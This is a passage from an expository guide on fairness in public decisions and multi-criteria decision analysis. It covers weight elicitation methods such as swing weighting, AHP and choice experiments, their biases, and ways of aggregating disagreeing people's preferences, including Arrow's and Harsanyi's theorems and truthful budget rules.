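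The limits describe the worst case and assume a fixed population. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) modelled a lender whose decisions change its customers' later credit scores. A policy that gave more weight to fairness looked worse for the lender at first, but could reduce its loss once accepted borrowers had repaid and improved their scores. Under some measures of loss, however, the improvement came from customers becoming less creditworthy and therefore easier to classify.

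### What a safeguard cost in 5,040 school closure plans

In *A Sandbox for Hard Choices*, Chrzan and Pearman (2026) came closer to a real decision by simulating school closures with data from a large urban district in California that wanted to save money and remove empty seats. Their program goes down a ranked list of schools and closes each one that meets the plan's rules, until it reaches a target or runs out of schools. They varied seven rules, including how far pupils may have to travel and how the list is ranked, and ran all 5,040 combinations.

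One rule was a fairness safeguard for six groups, including Black, Latino and low-income students and students with disabilities. The program ruled out closing a school if that would push a group's share of the affected students more than 3.5 percentage points above its share of the district's students.

On average, the safeguard made the closures more proportional by 1.0 standard deviation, a measure of how widely the simulated plans differed. It reduced savings by 1.4 standard deviations and the number of seats removed by 1.5. These reductions were large compared with the other differences between plans, but they don't translate directly into dollars or a price of fairness. Chrzan and Pearman tested only the 3.5-point limit, so they can't show whether a 5-point limit would have kept most of the benefit while losing less of the savings.

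Some rules made plans both less fair and less efficient. Closing the smallest schools first, a seemingly neutral rule, worsened proportionality by 0.35 standard deviations, savings by 0.27 and seat removal by 0.49 compared with closing schools in a random order. Strictly limiting how many schools could receive displaced pupils, a rule meant to keep classmates together, worsened proportionality by 0.58 and savings by 0.50.

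A ranking that combined academic results, use of resources and historical inequality improved all three outcomes, though only by 0.11 to 0.13. Adding the safeguard to this ranking brought the conflict back. All the results come from one district, and they would probably differ in a city with different housing patterns. They also measure who would have to change schools, which is a poor guide to how much each family would mind.

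### What people choose when they divide

If the formulas disagree, the council might ask which one matches people's sense of fairness. *On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) compares several rules, including the sum, maximin and bargaining solutions, with people's judgements about how to share goods between two people.

The answers depended on why the two people differed. When they needed fruit for a vitamin and one of them absorbed it poorly, most respondents gave that person more, so that both ended up equally healthy. This matches maximin and contradicts the Nash product, which splits the fruit evenly however badly one person absorbs the vitamin. When the two people differed only in how much they liked the fruit, which could produce the same numbers in a utility table, far fewer respondents tried to equalise the benefit, and many preferred to give the fruit to whoever enjoyed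 it most.

People may also reject Pareto optimality. Herreiner and Puppe (2007) tested competing ideas of fairness with a questionnaire. In one problem, three items were worth 49, 46 and 5 points to one person and 47, 48 and 5 to another. If each person gets their favourite item, they have 49 and 48 points, and the small item is left over. According to the results reprinted in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), 70.4 per cent of respondents left the small item unassigned. Only 23.2 per cent gave it to the second person, for a result of 49 and 53, although this would have taken nothing from the first person. Throwing away 5 imaginary points is easy, so the result doesn't show that people would accept the same waste of hospital beds or bus services.

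What people deserve also matters. Bar-Hillel (1992), in *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, examines the proportionality rule, under which two people's rewards should be proportional to their standing on some relevant measure. If the measure is boxes of apples picked, two workers who pick 60 and 40 boxes should split £100 into £60 and £40. The rule doesn't specify the measure, and if it were the number of children each worker had to feed, the split could be reversed.

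*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question, with more than 65,000 participants in 60 countries. According to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, participants made a real decision, as third parties, about whether to redistribute money between two other people. Whether the inequality came from luck or merit affected their choices much more than whether redistribution was costly. In an earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden in the United States and Norway, Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. In both countries, people accepted far more inequality when it came from merit than from luck, and a cost of redistribution made almost no difference.

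People in different countries also disagreed about which inequalities are fair. The view that inequality is fair if it comes from merit but not if it comes from luck was most common in the West. In many countries, substantial numbers of people wanted equal shares whatever the cause, or accepted inequality even when it came from luck.

These findings are a problem for every formula in this section, because each ranks plans using only the utilities, the starting point and the best each party could get. The ranking is therefore the same whether Hill has poor buses because its residents chose to live far out or because the council neglected it for 20 years. The council can allow for such reasons by giving Hill's points extra weight, but it would have to decide how much, and the residents of Centre and Hill would probably disagree.

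## Asking one person how much each objective matters

Before a council can deal with disagreements between residents, it has to find out what trade-offs each resident would make. Decision analysts call this elicitation. The council can ask how important each objective is, but to turn an answer into a weight, it also needs to know what range of outcomes the resident had in mind for that objective.

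Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives the example of a job seeker whose most important goal is a high salary, but who wouldn't take an otherwise worse job because it paid ten Finnish marks more. Salary is still the most important goal, but the difference between the two salaries is too small to decide the choice. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British government's manual on spending decisions, has a similar example about family cars. Most buyers would give safety a large weight, but its weight should be small if all the cars on the list are about equally safe.

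A weight therefore has to describe how much a particular change matters, usually the change from the worst level among the options to the best. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) calls weighting by importance alone a common mistake of inexperienced analysts and says the results are invalid.

### Swing weighting

The guide recommends swing weighting instead. For example, a school district official might compare timetables on three objectives. The share of high school students who start before 8:00 ranges from 70 per cent to 10 per cent, the yearly cost of buses from $10 million to $6 million, and the average journey from 40 minutes to 30.

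The analyst asks the official to imagine a timetable with the worst figure on all three objectives, and to say which figure they would most like to move from worst to best. The official chooses early starts, and the analyst gives that swing 100 points. The official judges the swing in cost to be 60 per cent as valuable and the swing in journey time 40 per cent, so these get 60 and 40 points. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

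| Objective | Worst to best | Points | Weight | Value of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early starts | 70% to 10% | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 60 = 0.0083 per percentage point |
| Cost | $10m to $6m | 60 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 4 = 0.075 per $1 million |
| Journey | 40 to 30 minutes | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 10 = 0.02 per minute |

The last column gives the trade-off rates. Reducing early starts by one percentage point is worth 0.0083 / 0.075 = $0.111 million, or about $111,000 a year. Cutting a minute from the average journey is worth about $267,000. The official may never have put a price on these objectives, so the analyst should read the figures back and ask whether they seem right.

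The official can also check the points by comparing two timetables. Cost and journey time together have 100 points, the same as early starts. A timetable with 10 per cent early starts, a cost of $10 million and a 40-minute journey should therefore seem as good to the official as one with 70 per cent early starts, a cost of $6 million and a 30-minute journey. If one seems clearly better, some of the points are wrong.

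These prices assume that every percentage point is worth the same. To test this, the analyst can ask the official which level splits the swing into two parts of equal value. If the official says 50 per cent, each of the first 20 points is worth about $167,000 and each of the remaining 40 about $83,000.

The analyst can also ask for a price directly. If early starts are at 70 per cent and spending is $6 million, how low would early starts have to go to justify spending $10 million? An answer of 34 per cent means that a 36-point reduction is worth $4 million, which is again about $111,000 per point. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) lists 12 errors that people often make when they set such rates.

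### When the range changes

Suppose the most expensive timetables are removed, so that cost runs only from $8 million to $6 million. A dollar matters to the official as much as before, but the swing in cost is half as large, so it gets 30 points instead of 60. The total falls to 170, and the weights become 0.59 for early starts, 0.18 for cost and 0.24 for journeys. The price of a percentage point is still $111,000.

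If the analyst kept the old weights, the price per point would fall to (0.5 / 60) / (0.3 / 2) = $0.056 million, or $56,000. A timetable might reduce early starts by 20 points for an extra $1.5 million. At the official's real price, that reduction is worth $2.2 million, so the timetable is a good buy. With the old weights, the analyst would value the reduction at $1.1 million and reject the timetable.

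Monat (2009) gives an example of a similar mistake in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. A car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each, then compares cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Each objective's scores run from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best. The cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 points to 3.0, although it saves only $200 and is worst or joint worst on everything else. Fully adjusting the weights for the narrow price range would reduce the weight on price to 0.18, and the most expensive car would win by 8.2 to 1.8.

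People rarely adjust that much. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had college students weigh the features of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, and Monat reports that the ranges of those features had a negligible effect on the weights. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking. Monat gives the results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. They were 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) tested two methods and found an average of 0.34.

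Swing weighting therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Monat calculated the car buyer's weights for an index of 0.62, the same as in Fischer's test of swing weighting. Price then has a weight of 0.51, and the cheapest car still wins by 5.1 points to 4.9.

Monat suggests fixing one broad range for each objective in advance, based on the best and worst levels the person can imagine, and then asking how much each objective matters. The weights then don't have to change when options are added or removed. But this works only if people think of the stated range when they answer, and the experiments give little reason to expect that. Telling people what trade-offs their answers imply is a more direct safeguard.

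### The analytic hierarchy process

*Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviewed 61 environmental and energy decisions. Twenty of them used the analytic hierarchy process, a method based on pairwise comparisons that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. The American organ network has also used pairwise comparisons to ask the public about its priorities.

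In this method, people compare objectives two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose the official rates early starts 2 over cost and 3 over journeys, and cost 2 over journeys. The analyst enters these ratings in a matrix, and their reciprocals for the reverse comparisons.

| | Early starts | Cost | Journey | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early starts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.54 |
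| Cost | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Journey | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.16 |

With three objectives, each weight is the cube root of the product of the numbers in its row, divided by the sum of the three cube roots. Here the cube roots are 1.82, 1 and 0.55. For longer lists, Saaty's method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which a computer calculates.

The ratings are slightly inconsistent. If early starts matter twice as much as cost, and cost twice as much as journeys, early starts should matter four times as much as journeys, but the official said three. The consistency ratio measures this disagreement. The calculation starts by multiplying each number in a row by its column's weight, adding the results, and dividing by the row's own weight. For early starts this gives (1 × 0.540 + 2 × 0.297 + 3 × 0.163) / 0.540 = 3.009. Perfectly consistent ratings would give 3, the number of objectives. Dividing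 the excess by 2, one less than the number of objectives, gives 0.0046. Dividing that by 0.58, the typical figure for random ratings, gives a consistency ratio of 0.008.

Under Saaty's rule of thumb, ratios up to 0.1 are acceptable. If the official had instead rated journeys 3 against early starts, the ratings would be circular and the ratio would be 0.63, so the analyst would ask the official to reconsider.

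The check finds contradictions but not misunderstandings, so someone who consistently ignores the ranges will pass it. Marttunen and colleagues note that the comparisons usually leave the ranges out. The scale also limits the weights, so even an objective 9 times as important as each of the others can't have a weight above 0.75 when there are four objectives, or 0.50 when there are ten.

A longer dispute concerns rank reversal. Suppose cost and journey time have equal weights, and a person rates the Blue timetable four times as good as Red on cost, and Red three times as good as Blue on journey time. The original method scales the scores on each objective to add up to 1, so Blue gets (0.8 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.525 and Red gets 0.475. Then a planner adds Green, an exact copy of Blue. Red's scores become 1/9 on cost and 3/5 on journey time, for an average of 0.356, while Blue and Green get 0.322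 each. Red now ranks first, although the person's opinions of Blue and Red haven't changed.

Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example of this in 1983. Saaty replied that a copy can matter, because some things are worth less when they are no longer unique. In his later version of the method, analysts can also divide each score by the best score instead of the total. Blue then beats Red by 0.667 to 0.625, whether or not Green is included.

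For bus timetables the critics are right, since a timetable doesn't get worse because an identical one is on the list. The cause is closely related to the range problem. Adding Green changes what one point on each scale means, but the weights stay the same. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2009) warns that in methods that add weighted scores, including this one, the ranking of the options depends on the choice of scoring scales if the weights don't change.

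### Choosing between whole timetables

Many people find it easier to choose between two complete timetables than to rate objectives. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents make a series of such choices, and a statistical model estimates the weights on each objective that best explain their choices. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues note in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) that people make fewer errors when they only choose than when they also say how strongly they prefer an option. Surveys usually have no more than about ten questions, to avoid tiring respondents.

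The standard model assumes that people usually choose the timetable they value more, but not always. If U is a timetable's total value, the probability P of choosing A over B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)), so U_A − U_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose 75 per cent of respondents would spend an extra $1 million to reduce early starts by 20 points, but only 31 per cent would spend an extra $2 million to reduce them by 10. If b is the value of one point and c is the value of $1 million, then

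20b − c = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

10b − 2c = ln(0.31 / 0.69) = −0.80

The solution is b = 0.10 and c = 0.90, so a point is worth 0.10 / 0.90 of $1 million, or $111,000. A real survey would include more objectives and more pairs, and the extra pairs would also make it possible to check how well the model fits.

Respondents see actual levels of each objective, so the ranges are hard to ignore. But ten choices are rarely enough to estimate one person's weights precisely, so analysts usually pool many people's answers. Pooling can hide disagreement, because the 75 per cent could mean either that everyone leaned towards paying or that three-quarters would definitely pay and a quarter never would.

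### Letting each answer decide the next question

An analyst advising one person can ask fewer questions by choosing each one based on the previous answers. Suppose the official has only three timetables to choose from, all with the same average journey.

| Timetable | Early starts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Later | 10% | $10.0m |
| Mixed | 28% | $7.6m |
| Cheap | 70% | $6.0m |

The computer first offers Later and Cheap. The official chooses Later, so 60 points are worth more than $4 million to them, or more than about $67,000 each. The computer then offers Later and Mixed. The official chooses Mixed, so the 18 extra points from Later are worth less than $2.4 million, or less than about $133,000 each. Mixed is the best timetable for any value between these two limits, so the computer can stop asking.

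With more objectives, the computer keeps track of every set of weights that fits the answers so far. Regret is how much worse the recommended option could be than the best one under any of those weights. For each question it could ask, the computer calculates how much regret would remain after the least helpful answer, then asks the question for which that amount is smallest. *Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Assistance in Social Work-Related Interventions*, from the USC Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society, also lets people answer that they are indifferent.

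Vayanos and colleagues designed their version with Los Angeles in mind, where more than 66,000 people were homeless on any night and 22,769 housing units had become available in a year. They used the records of 22,165 homeless adults to create 25 possible policies for allocating housing. They described each policy using 17 measures: one of effectiveness, two of simplicity and 14 of fairness, such as the share of each racial group still housed after a year.

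After seven questions, the program consistently recommended the best policy when the answers contained no errors, and one of the six best when they contained some. The answers came from 50 simulated decision-makers rather than from officials, so the test shows that the program searches efficiently, but not that a person can reliably compare two policies described by 17 numbers.

### Weights from a ranking

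Some people will rank the swings but not give numbers. Analysts can then use surrogate weights, which a formula derives from the ranking alone. Danielson describes three common formulas. For the official's ranking of early starts, cost and journeys, each gives different weights and a different price for one percentage point.

| Formula | Calculation | Weights | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | 3, 2 and 1, divided by their total | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | $100,000 |
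| Rank reciprocal | 1, 1/2 and 1/3, divided by their total | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | $133,000 |
| Rank order centroid | Average of all weights in this order | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | $147,000 |

The centroid weight for rank i among N objectives is (1/i + … + 1/N) / N, so the top weight here is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.61. In simulations from 1996 that Danielson cites, this formula led to better choices than the other two formulas or equal weights. We would expect this if every set of weights in the right order is equally likely, because the centroid is the average of those sets. The formula does worse for people whose real weights are fairly even.

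People can add some information about the gaps. In the Simos method, they arrange cards in order and insert blank ones where a gap is large. One blank card between early starts and cost puts the three objectives in positions 4, 2 and 1, which gives weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Danielson reports that using gaps can improve the results considerably. Danielson also reports that a 2024 review favoured one such method, which Danielson had helped to develop.

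### Splitting, anchoring and equal weights

Splitting bias is the extra weight that a topic gains when it is divided into several parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) tested for it in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. Marttunen and colleagues found five such studies, and splitting an objective changed the weights in all of them.

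One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. Weights from employees of an electric utility supported this. Suppose the official's real weight for cost is 0.3, but they adjust only halfway towards it. With three objectives, they start at 0.33 and stop at 0.32. If the analyst splits cost into fuel and wages, each with a real weight of 0.15, they start at 0.25 and stop at 0.20 for each, so the total weight on cost rises from 0.32 to 0.40.

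In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) objected that the early studies had averaged weights over large groups, and that such averages tend towards equal weights whatever individuals do. In a later experiment, Pöyhönen found that splitting an objective changed individuals' weights too, and offered another explanation, which was that people often use numbers such as 100, 70 and 50 only to show rank order, so each extra item gets a fairly high number of its own.

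Warning people about this bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training reduced it among local residents and students in a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. Marttunen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the bias persists even when people know they should avoid it. One precaution is to ask people to weight the main objectives before showing them how those objectives divide.

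That precaution can cause another distortion. If the official gives two main objectives a weight of 0.5 each, and one has two parts while the other has five, the parts of the first get 0.25 on average and the parts of the second get 0.10. Marttunen and colleagues found signs of this distortion in real decisions. But in 96 sets of weights from ten cases, they found no evidence of an equalising bias, the supposed tendency to give everything the same weight. Most evidence for that bias comes from experiments on dividing money or estimating probabilities, and those results may not apply to weights.

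### Eleven people and a university's energy supply

*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) uses swing weighting to plan the energy system of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which has to stop emitting greenhouse gases by 2045. The researchers generated 691 possible energy systems and scored them on 11 measures. They obtained 11 sets of preferences by interviewing stakeholders, including managers, students, staff and a climate group.

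One stakeholder declined to weight the environmental objectives, explaining that long experience in the field made it hard to give general preferences based on those measures. But Bergup and colleagues, when comparing the stakeholders, describe this person as giving the environment a relatively low weight. Declining to give a weight is different from giving a low one, and an analyst could treat the weight as unknown and test how much the result depends on it.

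Another stakeholder gave energy diversity a weight of zero because more kinds of technology would need more staff. Staffing was already a separate objective, so the analyst should ask whether diversity would matter if the number of staff stayed the same.

The researchers also tested whether stakeholders thought strong performance on one objective could make up for weak performance on another, by asking them whether hypothetical options were equally good overall. The stakeholders largely rejected the answers implied by adding up the weighted scores, even though they had just supplied the weights.

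### Alternatives to adding

Adding up scores is valid only if the trade-off between any two objectives stays the same whatever happens on a third. The Government Analysis Function guide says an analyst should be suspicious when people answer "it depends". Often the simplest solution is to change the objectives. If passengers value a fast bus only when it is punctual, the planners could replace speed and punctuality with the time passengers must allow for the journey.

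People may also dislike uneven options because the first improvements on each objective matter most to them. An additive formula can account for this with curved scales, like the one on which the first 20 points of early starts were worth twice as much as later points. The analyst should rule out this explanation before giving up the additive formula.

If people still object, a weighted power mean needs only one extra number, γ:

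V = (Σ wᵢvᵢ^γ)^(1/γ)

Here vᵢ is the score on objective i, from 0 for worst to 1 for best. At γ = 1 this is ordinary addition, and lower values penalise uneven results. Bergup and colleagues used γ = 0.2. With two equally weighted objectives, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same total as 0.5 and 0.5 at γ = 1. At γ = 0.2, the uneven option gets 0.34 and the even one gets 0.50.

With equal weights and γ = 0.2, this formula selects Middle, the compromise bus timetable that no weighted sum could select. Middle scores 0.40 and each of the other four less than 0.10. Those four score so low because each is the worst on the list for some objective, so adding a timetable can change the result. If somebody adds one that costs £8 million and is otherwise unremarkable, Village is no longer the most expensive, and it scores 0.60 to Middle's 0.53, even after the council doubles cost's weight relative to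 the others to match the wider range. A power mean therefore needs a fixed zero for each objective, such as the point at which a service becomes useless, and setting it takes one more question per objective.

Outranking methods, such as ELECTRE, use vetoes to limit how far gains on some objectives can make up for a loss on another. One timetable outranks another if it is at least as good on objectives with enough total weight and isn't far worse on any of the rest. With the official's weights, early starts and journeys make up 0.7 of the total, but a veto could still block a timetable that is better on both if it costs over $3 million more. Analysts may need to ask for three thresholds per objective, or 30 answers for ten objectives. These methods only rank the timetables, so they can't show whether a better one is worth its extra cost.

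### Which method to use

| Method | Work for ten objectives | What it can detect | How easily others can follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | Rank and rate ten swings | Contradictions, if the analyst adds check questions | Easily, because the points and prices are visible |
| Trade-off questions | At least nine exact judgements of equal value | Contradictions, if the analyst asks about extra pairs | Easily |
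| Analytic hierarchy process | 45 ratings | Contradictions, but not neglect of ranges | With difficulty, because of the matrix |
| Choice experiment | About ten choices each from many people | Random answers and poor fit | The choices are clear but the statistics are not |
| Adaptive questions | Depends on the options; seven choices in the Los Angeles simulation | Answers that no weights could explain | The choices are clear but the reasons for each question are not |
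| Ranking with surrogate weights | Put ten swings in order | Very little | Easily, but the choice of formula is arbitrary |

Swing weighting is the best starting point for a few officials who can spend an afternoon with an analyst, followed by trade-off questions about the two or three most important exchange rates between objectives. Fischer found that trade-off questions gave the top objective more weight than the other methods did, so a large difference between the two sets of answers is a reason to discuss them further rather than average them.

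A choice experiment suits a large public survey because residents don't need to understand weights. Adaptive questions are better when one person has little time and must choose from a fixed list. The answers may not help much if a new option appears later, because the questions stop once the original options can be ranked. The analytic hierarchy process is reasonable for a short list if the questions include the ranges, and its consistency check is useful when nobody is present to notice a confused answer. Surrogate weights are a fallback for people who refuse to give numbers, and the analyst should try more than one formula.

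By testing how far the weights can move, as with the town's timetables, the analyst can also find out which further questions are worth asking. In the British supplement's worked example, option A beats option C until the second of four objectives gains ten percentage points of weight from two of the others. The analyst should therefore ask more about that objective, but can stop asking about options B and D, which are far behind with either set of weights.

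## Combining the weights of people who disagree

The simplest way to combine several people's weights is to average them. Suppose a finance councillor gives savings a weight of 0.9 and access to services 0.1, while a transport councillor gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The council has three plans, and this time higher scores are better.

| Plan | Savings | Access | Score with average weights | Finance councillor's score | Transport councillor's score |
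|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.05 | **0.525** | 0.905 | 0.145 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Z | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

With the average weights of 0.5 and 0.5, X wins. The transport councillor gets only 0.145 from X, although Z would give both councillors 0.45. The average weights describe somebody who cares equally about savings and access, and neither councillor does.

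### Combining evaluations instead

The council could score every plan twice, once with each councillor's weights, and then combine the scores. If it adds them, the ranking stays the same, because the totals of 1.05, 1.00 and 0.90 are double the scores with average weights. Averaging weights is therefore equivalent to using the utilitarian sum, though usually nobody notices that this choice has been made. With separate scores, the council can use another sharing rule. The Nash product is 0.13 for X, 0.09 for Y and 0.20 for Z, so it selects Z, as does maximin.

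Z has a weakness too. If the council tossed a coin between X and Y, the finance councillor's expected score would be 0.50 and the transport councillor's 0.52, both higher than 0.45. A council that faces the same choice every year could alternate between X and Y. But if a council is deciding where to build a hospital, a coin toss would leave one councillor with a very low score for decades, so the case for Z is stronger.

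Separate evaluations also allow for people who disagree about whether something is good. Wolfert (2026), in *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, points out that one person may see a benefit where another sees a drawback. A later last bus helps shift workers and annoys people who live beside the stop, and no average weight on "late buses" can represent both. Adding up each person's own preferences does give a single best plan, as Wolfert argues, but which plan that is still depends on how much each person counts.

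### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Sometimes a council has only rankings, because people find it easier to rank plans than to score them. Suppose three residents rank three of the town's bus timetables, and each resident cares about a single objective.

| The resident cares about | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Budget | Express | Village |
| Average journey | Express | Village | Budget |
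| Longest journey | Village | Budget | Express |

Budget beats Express by two votes to one, Express beats Village and Village beats Budget, so majority voting goes round in a circle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other way of combining rankings avoids trouble completely. With at least three options and two voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking from every possible set of individual rankings.
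- If everybody prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

The Borda rule, for example, breaks the third condition. It gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Suppose three residents rank the timetables Budget, Express, Village, and two rank them Express, Village, Budget. With two points for a first place and one for a second, Express wins with 7 points to Budget's 6. If the council withdraws Village, which came last, Budget beats Express by three votes to two.

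Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use nothing but rankings, so it doesn't show that every group decision is arbitrary. The councillors' scores for X, Y and Z also show how much better one plan is than another, though this helps only if a point on one councillor's scale is comparable to a point on the other's. The theorem also allows for rules that work when opinions follow a pattern. For example, if the options differ only in cost, and each resident likes an option less the further it is from their ideal cost, majority voting can't produce a cycle in which every option loses to another.

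The same table can describe one planner instead of three residents, with each row showing how the timetables rank on one objective. Arrow's theorem then applies to the objectives. If the planner combines the rankings without asking how large the differences are, and meets the theorem's other conditions, then there must be one objective whose ranking of any two timetables always decides their order in the combined ranking, unless it ranks them equally. Arrow and Hervé Raynaud wrote a book on this use of the theorem in 1986. This result is easier to avoid with objectives than with people, because a planner can say how many minutes are worth £1 million, and a weighted sum with fixed ranges uses that information. If the ranges depend on which options are on the list, adding an option can again reverse the order of two others.

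### Harsanyi's argument for adding

If the scores are comparable, the council still needs a reason to add them rather than multiply them or look at the lowest. Harsanyi's argument for the utilitarian rule, published in 1955, gives one. In its exact form it is a theorem about lotteries, meaning options whose results depend on known probabilities, and it has three conditions. Each person ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The group does the same with a utility of its own. And if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant:

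W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

If the group must also prefer any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, every weight is positive. The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be. Doubling the scale of one person's utility and halving that person's weight gives the same ranking.

The coin toss between X and Y shows why the conditions lead to a sum. Suppose the councillors' scores reflect their attitudes to risk, and the council ranks Z above both X and Y. If the council maximises expected utility, it must also rank Z above a coin toss between X and Y. But both councillors prefer the coin toss, so the council has to overrule them or stop maximising expected utility. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group may have good reason not to maximise expected utility. A coin toss gives both councillors a chance of getting their way, which seems fairer than imposing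 X. But a weighted sum can never rank a toss above the better of its two outcomes.

Amartya Sen objected instead that Harsanyi's utilities represent people's choices between lotteries and needn't measure their welfare. Suppose we can measure welfare, and two people dislike risk so much that they choose whatever maximises the expected square root of their own welfare. One plan gives them welfare of 25 and 1, and another gives them 12 each. Total welfare is higher under the first plan, by 26 to 24, but the sum of Harsanyi's utilities is higher under the second, by 6.9 to 6. The theorem supports adding the square roots, so it doesn't support the usual utilitarian recommendation to maximise total welfare. It applies even less directly to weights from a swing-weighting interview, because the analyst never asked about risk.

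### When people also disagree about the facts

In Harsanyi's theorem everybody agrees on the probabilities. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the result breaks down when they don't.

Suppose the council proposes a new bus interchange. A shopkeeper wants more visitors in the street and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the interchange will bring them. A neighbour wants fewer visitors and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will draw them away. Each would gain 10 points of utility if they are right, lose 10 if they are wrong, and lose 1 to tax either way. Both expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5 points, so both support the plan. But whatever happens, one of them gains 10 points and the other loses 10, so if the council adds up their expected utilities using any single probability, it gets −2 and rejects the plan.

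Mongin proved that this is a general problem. If people differ enough in both their probabilities and their utilities, a group with a single set of each can't respect every unanimous preference unless it adopts one person's views.

Averaging weights and scores can fail in the same way. Suppose one resident puts 0.8 of the weight on comfort and 0.2 on speed, and scores plan A 1 for comfort and 0 for speed. Another resident reverses both the weights and the scores. Both rate A 0.8 overall, and both rate plan B 0.6 because they score it 0.6 on each objective. An analyst who averages the weights and the scores separately gets 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, and recommends B even though both residents prefer A.

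Overruling them may be right, since at least one of them is mistaken about A. But it is better to settle the forecasts first, then ask for weights with everyone looking at the same table of scores. This works only if people trust whoever produced the table.

### Exaggeration

People who know how the council will combine their answers may not answer honestly. Suppose five residents want cost to have weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4. If the resident who wants 0.6 asks for 1 instead, the mean rises to 0.48, which is closer to 0.6.

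This resident can't shift the median, or middle value, in the same way. It stays at 0.4 whatever number above 0.4 they give, and a number below 0.4 could only move it further from the result they want. Anyone who only wants the result to be as close as possible to their own figure therefore does best by giving that figure honestly. This is a rare case that falls outside a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that with three or more possible results and no restriction on preferences, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a dishonest vote.

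The median works on one number at a time, but a set of weights contains several. Suppose three residents divide the weight among cost, average journey and longest journey as follows.

| | Cost | Average journey | Longest journey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Resident B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Resident C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

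The medians add up to 0.9. If the analyst scales them up to 1, each objective gets a third, but people can again gain by exaggerating. Suppose A lowers their stated weight for the average journey from 0.3 to 0.25 and raises the one for cost to 0.65. The scaled weight for the average journey becomes 0.29, and the other two become 0.35. The gaps between these and A's true weights add up to 0.51, compared with 0.53 when A was honest.

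### Truthful rules for dividing a budget

A set of weights, like a division of a budget, consists of shares that add up to 1. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues found a family of rules that resist exaggeration as the median does and always produce shares that add up to 1.

Their method adds imaginary voters, which they call phantoms. With three real voters there are four phantoms. In one version, the phantoms give every item shares of 0, t, 2t and 3t, each capped at 1. The computer takes the median of the seven figures for each item and raises t from zero until the medians add up to 1. For the three residents, each median reaches 0.3 and stays there until t passes 0.3, then rises with t to a third. If A now tries the same trick, the result doesn't change.

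This version is also proportional. If six people want the whole budget for parks, three want it for libraries and one wants it for roads, the shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Another rule in the family minimises the total distance between the result and everybody's proposals, and it favours majorities heavily. If 100 people want everything for one project and 99 want everything for another, the first project gets the whole budget. But Freeman and colleagues proved that, once there are enough items, this is the only Pareto-optimal rule in the family, so a council choosing from the family can't have both Pareto-optimality and proportionality.

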